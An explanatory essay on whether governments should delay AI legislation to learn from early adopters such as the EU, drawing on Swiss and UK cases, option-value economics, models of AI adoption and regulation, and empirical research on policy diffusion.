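# Should regulators deliberately wait and learn from other jurisdictions' AI rules?

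## What does it mean for a regulator to wait and learn?

A mid-sized country that has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) can pass one now or in two years. If its parliament acts now, people gain legal protection sooner, but the drafters have to choose among designs that hardly anyone has tried. If parliament waits, the drafters can first see how rules work in the European Union (EU), China, South Korea or the US states, but companies at home keep deploying AI under whatever older laws apply. Regulators face this choice with any new technology, but it is harder than usual with AI because the first laws are recent and the technology changes from month to month.

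An *early adopter* is a jurisdiction (a country, a US state or a bloc such as the EU) that makes a rule before most others have one. A *follower* decides after such a rule exists. *Deliberate waiting* means postponing a rule to observe results elsewhere, with the intention of deciding later. A government is not deliberately waiting if it puts off a law without studying other jurisdictions' laws, or if it studies them but never intends to decide.

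### Telling deliberate waiting from other delays

Most delays look alike from outside, since there is no law in any of them and outsiders cannot observe a government's intentions. But a government that waits in order to learn can be expected to state publicly what question it wants answered, where it expects to find evidence, and by what date it will decide.

Switzerland did all of this. On 22 November 2023 its seven-member government, the Federal Council, ordered an overview of possible approaches to AI regulation, due by the end of 2024. The Council's announcement, *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023), told officials to look for approaches that built on Swiss law and were compatible with two sets of rules then still unfinished: the EU's AI Act and an AI convention from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The government planned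 to commission a draft law in 2025. Digital Watch's *Switzerland takes a wait-and-see approach to AI regulations* described the country as weighing its options "without committing to anything concrete". That was fair about the content of the rules, but the government had committed to a timetable.

Between spring and autumn 2024, Swiss officials studied AI regulation in 20 countries on six continents. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) concluded that no single approach clearly prevailed and that, outside the EU, very few countries had binding law specifically on AI. It compared the content, application, scope, status and governance of each country's rules, but not their effects. It could hardly have done so, because the EU's AI Act had come into force only on 1 August 2024 and most of it was not due to apply for another two years.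 Even this careful waiting, then, at first taught officials how other governments had designed their rules but very little about how the rules worked. The officials advised waiting longer on product liability, writing that the adoption of a revised EU directive "must be awaited" before Switzerland decided on changes to its own law.

The Swiss government chose its approach to AI regulation on 12 February 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it will ratify the Council of Europe convention and amend Swiss law sector by sector where it can, with general rules only in areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection. It decided against following the EU's AI Act closely, which officials thought might ease exports to the EU but bring heavy regulation at home. The decision is not yet law, and the government has scheduled public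 consultation on its draft for spring 2027, more than three years after the original mandate.

The British position of early 2024 is harder to classify. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers accepted that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured", and said they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They had a question (what the risks are, and which measures reduce them) and sources of evidence, including a new AI Safety Institute and a central team to monitor risks, but no date for a decision. A&O Shearman's *What is in store for UK AI* found it unclear when understanding would count as mature, although press reports had suggested that the government would publish tests for deciding. Mondaq's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* mentions a deadline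 of the end of 2024, but only for an update on duties for developers of the most capable systems. The evidence also differed from the Swiss evidence. Ministers justified the delay by the need to understand the technology, and gave much less weight to seeing how other countries' laws turned out.

A Labour government took office that July and promised a law on safety testing for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Four months later, *A global AI rulebook?* (Bertuzzi, Hersey and Miller, 2024) reported that officials had given no timetable or details.

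Some delays have little to do with learning, because the government has not made up its mind. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers who cannot agree on the problem have no clear idea what to look for in foreign evidence.

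Elsewhere, legislators lack the votes to regulate. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new US Congress were keen to regulate AI, but that any bill would have to survive the veto of an administration that favours a light touch. Results from Brussels or Seoul would probably do little to move either side, because the legislators have already decided and the administration objects to heavy regulation on principle. Regulators can also lack staff. Bertuzzi and colleagues found a growing consensus in Britain that regulators need more capacity and skill to challenge what companies do, which a government fixes by hiring.

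A government may also hold back because it depends on foreign suppliers. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the reason was that a law Britain passed alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas. The EU's experience should indicate whether developers withhold models from a stricter jurisdiction, but a minister who meant to learn from it would name that question and set a date for reviewing the answer.

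### How rules spread

Political scientists call it *policy diffusion* when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. They commonly distinguish four routes: learning, imitation, competition and pressure from a larger power. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of all four.

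*Policy learning* means changing a decision because of evidence about how a policy worked elsewhere. A city learns if it bans smoking in restaurants because studies of earlier bans show that people smoke less and restaurants keep their income. *Imitation* means copying another jurisdiction's rule without regard to its results. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives the example of a Republican-controlled state that adopts a voter identification law because fellow Republicans elsewhere have done so. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child who keeps away from a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, and imitation to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

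Competition works through the fear of losing business or residents to a neighbour, and it can stop a rule as well as spread it. In 2024 a broad AI bill in Connecticut failed after business groups and Republican legislators argued that it would drive investment away. Pressure from a larger power works by penalising refusal. The US federal government, for instance, got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich report that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act.

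Of the four, only learning gives a government a reason to wait. A government that copies the EU because it is the EU could do so on the first day instead of waiting two years. But it is seldom possible to tell from a law's text which of the four produced it. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The EU pioneered this type of law, as Kashyap (2026) notes in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*. Vietnamese legislators may have thought the design was sound, wanted to be associated with respected regulators, or hoped to make trade with Europe easier, and the same text would fit any of these motives.

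The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because firms apply them worldwide or because other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012. Few international firms can afford to give up the EU market, and many find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to maintain several versions. Customers in other countries then get a product that meets EU rules even if their own parliament never voted on them.

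The AI Act also binds some foreign firms directly. A Swiss company has to comply if it places an AI system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use what its system produces. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, made the same point about foreign firms to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. She credited the EU with a "first-mover advantage" but did not expect the rest of the world to "copy and paste" its approach. If a country that trades heavily with the EU goes two years without a national AI law, its exporters may already be following European rules. The delay mostly leaves open how the country will treat domestic firms and public bodies.

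### What a follower might find out

Followers most want to know whether a rule reduces harm, and this is likely to take the longest to establish. Researchers could count smokers before and after a smoking ban, but there is no such simple count for the harms of AI. Shipan and Volden note that when success is hard to measure, policymakers may use a shortcut and treat broad adoption without later repeal as a sign that a policy works. It is safer to conclude that voters and industry tolerate the policy.

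A follower also wants to know how much compliance work a rule creates and what products firms delay or never build because of it. When EU institutions were about to approve the AI Act in 2024, Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* said it was unknown whether the law would encourage responsible use of AI or smother innovation. Answering that question requires evidence from firms that have had to comply.

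Enforcement problems appear sooner. Three months after the AI Act came into force, Bertuzzi and colleagues reported that no authority would be in place to enforce its bans for the first six months they applied, and that work on the technical standards meant to lower compliance costs was behind schedule.

Definitions can also fail quickly. The same journalists found companies worried that merely fine-tuning a model (training an existing one a little further for a particular task) might bring new legal obligations. China fared worse, because the boom in generative AI, which produces text and images, soon made its early rules outdated. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* judges that even the terminology became obsolete, and the regulators had to respond less than a year later.

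A regulator that waits two years is therefore likely to learn a fair amount about bad drafting and absent enforcers, something about cost, and not much about harm. That is useful, but it is less than the phrase "see how it works out" suggests.

### The case for waiting and the case against

In June 2024, shortly before the EU's AI law came into force, *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation*, a commentary on the British technology news site UKTN, compared the EU to the hare and Britain to the tortoise. It argued that the EU had rushed into detailed regulation of something it did not understand and could not have understood, and that Britain would do better by taking its time. British ministers had made a similar argument that February. They said that if they acted before they understood the risks, the country would lose some of the technology's benefits and find it harder to adapt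 when new risks appeared. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known *option value*.

The fable is an awkward choice because the tortoise wins by walking the whole time. A late mover benefits from waiting only when it acts. By December 2026 Britain had still not passed its law on frontier models, and the minister responsible for business was arguing against one.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that not acting "is not just a pause but a decision", because companies and users go on shaping the technology's place in society in the meantime. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before anyone starts to clean up. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that the most capable models are advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. The committee says that Britain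 lacks, among other things, powers to gain access to models, to stop a dangerous one, and to make companies report incidents. The lack of incident reports matters particularly for learning, because a government without them may know a good deal about how foreign laws are working but rather little about AI's effects at home.

Yet Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not conclude that governments should hurry, because an early AI law could guard against the wrong danger. They recall that in the early days of steam trains the authorities worried about passengers running out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They argue that parliaments can change laws, so nobody has to choose between one badly aimed law and none. They also concede that this is difficult in practice, because agreement on a rule is often hard to reach, institutions prefer stability, and rules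 tend to persist even when new evidence favours changing them.

Much of the disagreement about waiting comes down to that concession. A parliament that can easily amend a poor law risks little by acting early, and it gains experience of its own that it couldn't get from watching other countries. When laws are hard to change, the first version matters much more, and so does the chance to study other countries' mistakes before writing it.

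## When is waiting worth more than acting now?

The idea of option value used here goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, in which Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knew how much people would come to value it undeveloped. The land could be preserved now and developed later, but development could not be undone. They showed that if the decision maker expects to learn more later, preserving the land for now is worth more than a comparison of average benefits would suggest. The extra value comes from being able to use the later information, and it exists even for someone who does not mind risk.

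*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) builds a general theory of company investment on similar reasoning. An earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $300 in today's money, so the textbook advice is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is $386. Waiting loses a year of sales, but if the price falls, the firm avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost.

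Waiting is worth more here because the firm can't get its $800 back and can still build next year. If either condition didn't hold, the firm should decide on the ordinary calculation. Even when both hold, the firm should build now if the factory costs less than $642, because losing a year of sales would then matter more than the risk of a fall in price.

### A worked example

Suppose a parliament is considering an AI rule that would matter for ten years. With probability 0.6, the rule is good and the country gains 10 units of welfare a year from it. Otherwise, the rule is bad and the country loses 8 units a year. Another country has just adopted the same rule, and in two years its experience will show for certain whether the rule is good or bad. This assumption favors waiting, since foreign evidence is rarely so clear and may not carry over. To keep the arithmetic simple, a unit of welfare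 counts the same in every year.

If parliament acts now and can never repeal the rule, the average gain is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 a year, or 28 over ten years. If it waits two years and adopts the rule only if the rule is good, it has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 a year for eight years, an average gain of 48, so waiting is better.

But suppose that parliament can repeal a bad rule after two years. A good rule still brings 100 over the decade, which adds 60 to the average. A bad rule does harm worth only 16 before repeal, which subtracts 6.4. Acting now is therefore worth 53.6 on average, more than waiting.

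| Choice | If the rule is good (probability 0.6) | If the rule is bad (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no repeal | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Wait two years | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Act now, repeal after two years if bad | 100 | −16 | 53.6 |

Waiting has two effects. The country loses an average of 2.8 a year by going without the rule for two years, or 5.6 in total. Knowing the truth for the remaining eight years then saves it from a bad rule, which is worth 25.6. A parliament that can repeal its rule also gets the 25.6, without losing the 5.6. The benefit comes from being able to respond to the evidence when it arrives, and waiting is only one way to secure that.

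The case for waiting therefore depends largely on rules being hard to undo. In this example, waiting is better if a bad rule would stay in force for more than three years and nine months. It is also better if parliament gets only one opportunity to repeal the rule, after two years, and the probability of success is below about 78 percent.

Rules that look bad from the start are an exception, because waiting is better even when repeal is easy. If the rule had only a 0.4 chance of being good, it would lose 0.8 a year on average. Waiting would then be worth 32 and acting with the option of repeal 30.4, since on average the country gives up nothing by skipping the first two years. Ease of repeal determines whether to act now or wait only for rules that legislators already think are probably worth having.

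### How hard is it to undo a rule?

Repealing an AI law may take a single vote, but companies cannot recover what they have already spent to comply. These sunk costs may include hiring staff, commissioning audits and rebuilding products. Suppose that the rule in the example also requires a one-off outlay from companies. They are certain to pay it if parliament acts now, but if parliament waits, they pay it only if the rule turns out to be good. Once the outlay exceeds 14 units, which is less than a year and a half of a good rule's benefits, waiting is better even though parliament is sure to repeal a bad rule on time.

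Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, analyses this kind of cost for pollution policy, where a power company might have to install equipment to clean its smoke. If the government later reverses the policy, the company may avoid part of the cost, for instance because it has not yet spent all the money. Pindyck adds that firms would probably put off some investments if they knew a reversal was possible. That makes a provisional rule cheaper to abandon, but probably also less informative, since a government learns little about a law while companies put off investing to see whether it lasts.

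Rules also create groups with a reason to defend them. A large company that has paid to comply may come to like a law that makes it expensive for smaller rivals to enter the market. Auditors earn fees from the law, and an agency may owe its budget to it. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, lists both sunk costs and "political inflexibility" as sources of irreversibility in environmental policy. He notes that these economic obstacles often affect the best timing of a policy more than irreversible damage to the environment does. That finding is about environmental models, so it doesn't settle which matters more for AI.

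China's early rules and the planned revision of the EU's AI Act suggest that governments can revise AI laws fairly quickly. But revising a law is easier than removing it, and each revision may bring new compliance costs for firms that had adjusted to the old text. A government deciding whether to wait would do better to look at its own record of amending technology laws than to assume that laws are permanent or easy to change.

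### Harm can be irreversible too

So far the example assumes that a country without a rule for two years misses only two years of benefits and can then catch up. This makes waiting look better than it is if the harm from unregulated AI persists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the case of chatbots in secondary schools. Once pupils and teachers rely on them, schools may be unable to remove them, even if evidence later shows that pupils are learning less.

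Suppose that, if the rule was needed, two years without it would cause damage that no later law can repair. If that damage amounts to more than about 4.2 units in each of the remaining eight years, acting now is better than waiting, even when parliament can never repeal the rule. A permanent rule can therefore still be worth passing at once if it prevents permanent harm.

Pindyck writes that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions", and in his example a small change in one assumption can reverse the result. A policy to stop a pollutant costs society $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion in present value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it. But the harm per ton is uncertain, and in ten years society will learn whether it has risen or fallen by half. If 2 percent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year,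 waiting the ten years is better by $87 million. If only 1 percent disappears, the damage lasts longer and adopting the policy at once is better by $162 million.

He also finds that the value of waiting depends on how harmless the pollutant might turn out to be. When he widens the range of possible harm but keeps its average the same, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. It grows because society would have more reason to regret spending the $2 billion if the harm turned out to be low. The worst case also becomes worse, but that doesn't add to the value of waiting, because society would adopt the policy in that case anyway, now or in ten years, and the average harm in the meantime is unchanged. A legislator who defends waiting by arguing that AI's dangers are very uncertain is therefore relying on the possibility that the dangers are small.

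### Learning by waiting: Acemoglu and Lensman

Several economists have modeled this problem for AI, and they disagree mainly about how society finds out whether the technology is harmful. *Learning by waiting* means gaining information as time passes, without acting oneself. *Learning by doing* means gaining information only by using a technology or applying a rule.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn about a new technology's risks simply by waiting. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector using the technology suffers damage proportional to the technology's capability at the time, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster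 will come, but each year without one makes it less likely, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds the loss it can expect from getting stuck. To find that expected loss, Acemoglu and Lensman multiply four things:

- the current probability that a disaster is coming at all
- the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming
- the chance that the sector could not switch back
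- the size of the permanent loss in that case

As years pass without a disaster, the probability of one falls and the new technology's lead in productivity grows. Low-risk sectors should therefore adopt the technology early, and riskier ones later. Adoption under the best policy starts slowly and then usually speeds up.

In one illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The damage to a sector is one to five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the best path takes almost 60 years.

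A better technology should spread more slowly partly because the potential damage grows with its capabilities, and partly because a fast-growing technology would produce so much in the distant future that the output lost to a few years' delay now is small by comparison. Both reasons matter only when the potential damage is large. Where a sector's damage is small relative to its output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the right values for their parameters, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

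### Learning by doing: Gans and Guerreiro

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps much of this account but changes the source of information. His model has two periods, and society can discover harm only if people use AI. Wider use in the first period makes society more likely to notice any harm before the second. If AI is harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit, so a planner who knew this would stop using it.

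When society can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt AI faster. Wide early use shows sooner whether AI does more harm than good, and a planner can then stop if it does. Adopting faster can be right even for a planner who expects AI to do somewhat more harm than good, because early losses come with information that can improve later decisions. A very pessimistic planner should still not adopt AI.

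When society can't reverse adoption, whether to wait depends on the planner's expectations. An optimist, who expects more benefit than harm, should go more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, since wide use may lock in damage. A pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt AI at all, may do well to try it on a small scale to learn from the results. Gans contrasts this learning through use with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without any public use. Lab learning never gives a reason to speed up, and it favours delay when adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic. He classifies the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model as lab learning.

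The more accurate assumption probably depends on the harm. Specialists can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but laboratory tests are poor at revealing how people will change their behaviour once a product is widely used. Gans cites a social media algorithm that seems innocuous in the short term but has broader effects after deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman reply, in effect, that society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for fraud but less so for effects on schooling.

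In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how a regulator can get the benefits of learning by doing when it doesn't trust the developer's judgement. In their two-period model, one developer can release an algorithm to everybody or to a limited group of test users. A larger group is more likely to produce information but causes more harm to people outside the group. Developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic any particular developer is.

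This hidden optimism undermines taxes, the economist's usual remedy for harm to others. A tax on actual damage works if the developer and society agree about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, but it would have to tax more optimistic developers at a higher rate, which would give them a reason to pretend to be worried.

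Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule solves the problem. If the uncertainty about harm is low, the regulator permits full release. If it is high, the regulator caps the number of test users, looks at the results, and then either approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it directly controls how many people use the algorithm. They cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited rollout. However, Anthropic chose that restriction itself, whereas an unregulated developer in the paper's model tests on too many people.

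The second stage has value only if a released algorithm can be withdrawn. When Guerreiro and colleagues consider an irreversible release, the two-stage rule becomes a single decision. The regulator should allow an algorithm if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

### Learning both ways: a speed limit

In practice, evidence comes from both use and the passage of time, and the two can interact. A side effect may take both many users and several years to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both the scale and the time elapsed reveal information. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society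 does.

One proposed policy, called an adaptive speed limit, caps how far a firm may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself with only its own information, and raises it more quickly or more slowly as evidence arrives. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. For example, a health regulator might let a company offer a diagnostic system to 10,000 patients this year and decide next year's number after seeing the results.

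Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case outcome for a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, society can't do better than the regulator's own path. If the firm knows more and still goes slower than the limit, it must see some advantage in caution. Society benefits from that caution too, because it has more to lose from a bad outcome than the firm does, relative to what each gains from a good one.

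Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This matters because governments often cannot bind their successors. The proof does not determine how high the limit should be or how to enforce it, and they leave both questions to democratic debate.

They also don't think that slowing down is always right. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they were writing, and further scaling had taught people a great deal. But they add that slower scaling, apart from its benefits for learning, gives researchers and institutions time to make the technology less dangerous.

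### What changes when the thing delayed is a rule

These models are mostly about delaying AI, whereas a government that waits is delaying a law, and this difference reverses some of the conclusions. While parliament waits, companies keep deploying AI at the speed they choose. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model that speed is too high, because firms bear only part of the damage they risk. Gans mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, which suggests how far an unregulated market can be from adoption over several decades. It would be a mistake to cite the case for gradual adoption as a reason to delay a law that would slow adoption.

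The two kinds of delay also keep different options open. A country that delays chatbots in schools can still decide never to have them, while a country that delays the rule about them can still decide never to have the rule but may lose the chance to keep the chatbots out. Delaying a rule can also mean losing benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse, so a country that postpones a good safety rule may have to choose between using AI dangerously and using it less.

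Unlike evidence about a technology, evidence about whether a rule works also doesn't emerge with time alone, because somebody has to apply the rule to real companies. The early adopter learns by doing this, while a follower only has to wait for the results. Those results come from real conditions that a laboratory cannot offer.

The earlier example of a rule with only a 0.4 chance of being good shows how much this matters. Where no other country is trying the rule, adopting it with the option of repeal is worth 30.4, against nothing for never trying it, so even a doubtful parliament should experiment. Once another country has gone first, waiting is worth 32 and becomes the better choice. (If every country reasons this way, of course, nobody goes first.)

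A country without an AI law still learns from its own citizens' use of the technology, but only what somebody records. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator has to see test results and be able to order a withdrawal. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, it has to be able to enforce a cap. Both regulators need legal powers before the evidence arrives, so the models give little support to waiting without any law.

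Whether waiting is worth more than acting now probably depends on the rule. A duty to report serious AI incidents is fairly cheap to comply with and produces evidence from the day it applies, so a two-year delay mostly means two years of missing data. There is a stronger case for waiting on a licensing system that forces companies to redesign their products, because they can't recover much of that cost and a foreign trial could show whether it was worth paying. Even then, the government has to judge whether it could still repair the harm that licensing would prevent two years later.

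## Do governments learn from those who went first, or copy them?

The worked example assumed that a parliament which waits two years then adopts the rule only if it has worked abroad. Suppose instead that it adopts the rule whatever happened there. Its average gain over the decade is then 22.4 units. That is less than the 28 it would have gained by adopting the same rule permanently on the first day, because it went without the rule for two years and got nothing in return. Parliament doesn't have to be a perfect student, though. If there is more than about a 22 percent chance that it will act on the evidence, and it otherwise adopts the rule regardless, waiting is still better than a permanent rule. (A parliament that relies on repealing bad rules has to act on evidence too, in this case its own.)

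Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to find out how often governments act on evidence from elsewhere.

### Why learning is hard to detect

A law's text and adoption date rarely show whether the government learned from other governments or copied them. The government may also have paid them no attention, since two states with the same problem and similar politicians can find the same solution independently, one later than the other.

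*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model of how governments choose policies. In both, governments know where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it works, which they may discover between the model's two periods. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience. In the other, governments also learn from one another's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

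Suppose ten states never look at each other's policies. Each year, a state that has not yet tried a certain programme has a one in ten chance of trying it, and after a year it keeps the programme only if it works. If the programme works everywhere, six or seven states will probably have it after a decade. If it fails everywhere, on average no more than one state will be running it at any time. An observer who saw the good programme spread and the bad one die out could easily conclude that the states were learning from each other.

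Party politics makes it harder to tell whether one government influenced another. Governments of the same party tend to have voters with similar interests and demands, so they may try similar policies at the same time without any contact, according to *How do public officials learn about policy?*, a field experiment on policy diffusion.

Researchers have two main ways around this. The first is to check whether governments specifically follow places that got good results. This helps distinguish learning from imitation, but states working independently may still arrive at the same good design. The second is to run an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the evidence.

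### Governments that followed the results

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, found that US states were more likely to emulate successful children's health insurance programmes than failing ones. He studied the changes that states made between 1998 and 2001 under the Children's Health Insurance Program, which lets them design much of their own insurance for children in poor families. He paired each state with every other state in each year to see whose programme it had moved towards and how well that programme was doing.

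Success mattered more for changes that made a programme cheaper than for changes that made it more expensive, so states may have been readier to believe that a change worked when it also saved them money. Success also mattered more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did, which is surprising because one would expect agencies to employ more people who can read an evaluation. Two states could still have reached the same good design separately, a problem that Volden helped to point out two years later.

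In *Learning From Others*, Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) tried to measure what governments could have learned about hospital finance at each moment. Since the early 1980s, many rich countries have switched from reimbursing hospitals after treatment to paying them a fixed sum for each type of patient, which gives hospitals a reason to keep costs down. Gilardi and colleagues recorded when 19 countries passed national laws to introduce or revise this system between 1980 and 2005.

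For every country and year, the researchers worked out what a diligent official would have concluded from foreign experience. They compared recent trends in public health spending in all the other countries with how long each had used the new system. If spending grew more slowly where the system was well established, foreign experience favoured reform. They gave this conclusion more weight when the pattern was consistent across countries. Then they tested whether governments were more likely to reform when the evidence was favourable.

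Over the whole period, governments were no more likely to reform when foreign experience pointed to lower spending, but this changed greatly over time. In 1985, results abroad made no difference to the probability of reform. In 2000, a government was about 20 times more likely to reform if foreign experience pointed to a marked fall in spending than if it pointed to a marked rise. Gilardi and colleagues had expected the opposite trend, because sociologists argue that a practice spreads at first because it works and later because it has become respectable. They suggest that it makes sense for governments to wait for more evidence, because early results come from one or two countries that may be unusual.

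Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adopted the payment system in 1983. By 1985 other governments had two years of large-scale results, but there is no sign that they used them, which should worry anyone who plans to wait only two years.

Gilardi and colleagues can show only that governments later behaved as if an official had done the calculation, not that any official did. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, could go further because they controlled who received the evidence. At a convention in Brazil, they randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 percent attended.

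Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town was sending reminder letters. In the uninvited group, 32 percent of towns were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. The invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

Mayors were invited at random, so a shared problem or a similar electorate can't explain the difference. It is less certain that the research findings persuaded them, because Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They also chose a policy that is cheap and easy to carry out, unlike most AI rules.

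In a separate experiment, they offered 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, the results of a study on programmes for young children. The officials had received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and, on average, were willing to give up about $36 worth of them to see the results. Most then moved their estimate of the effect towards the study's finding, but about a quarter did not change their estimate.

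### Copying whatever is nearest

In 1981 Chile replaced its public pension system with private individual accounts, and over the next two decades several other Latin American countries adopted similar reforms. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studied how the reform spread, argued in 2005 that officials relied on mental shortcuts such as the availability heuristic, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. *Follow your Neighbor?* (Berliner, 2013) quotes his explanation that a neighbour's innovations are "much more concretely available than changes made halfway around the globe". Weyland also thought that officials drew overly firm conclusions from Chile's early success, which means they were learning from results, though poorly, rather than purely imitating.

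Berliner looked for the same habit in freedom-of-information laws, which give people a right to see government documents. More than 90 countries had one by 2013. He compared each law with every earlier one its drafters could have used as a model, 4,096 pairs of countries in all, and counted how many of 61 features the two laws shared.

On average, two countries had 44 percent of the features in common. The figure was 4.4 percentage points higher for countries in the same region, which amounts to two or three more shared features, and 6.3 points higher for countries whose capitals were within 500 kilometres of each other. A shared colonial history added 2.8 points and a shared language 1.8.

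Berliner found that a country's law was closer to its neighbours' laws than to those of distant countries, a comparison that removes the influence of anything peculiar to that country. The regional effect persisted when he allowed for similarities in political institutions and economic regulation. These checks largely answer the objection that neighbours would write similar laws anyway because they are alike in many ways, although neighbours may share legal habits that no index records.

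He found little sign that countries borrowed from those that had done well. Laws were no more similar to those of fast-growing countries, and there was only weak evidence that they were more similar to those of countries that had reduced corruption. But growth and corruption are very indirect measures of success. Legislators who wanted to learn from results would have needed to know whether a law helps people obtain documents, and neither they nor he had data on that across countries.

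Some of the copying was literal. Angola's 2002 law largely reproduces Portugal's 1993 law, including the order of certain articles and the requirements for members of the oversight commission. Legislators have similarly borrowed the wording of Europe's data protection law. But drafters who borrow sometimes compare alternatives first. Serbian drafters studied laws from the United States, Denmark, Norway, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Slovakia before writing their own, and Serbia's law ranked first in the international rating that Berliner used for his comparison. That rating is based on the text of each law. The Serbian drafters, like the Swiss officials who later surveyed AI rules in 20 countries, could compare designs more easily than effects.

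### Party and ideology

Neighbours used to be the most important influence on US states as well. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each state without a given law, they looked at the third of other states most similar to it and checked whether more of them had adopted the law than would be expected by chance. They repeated this for several kinds of similarity, including location, population and economy, voting, and governing party.

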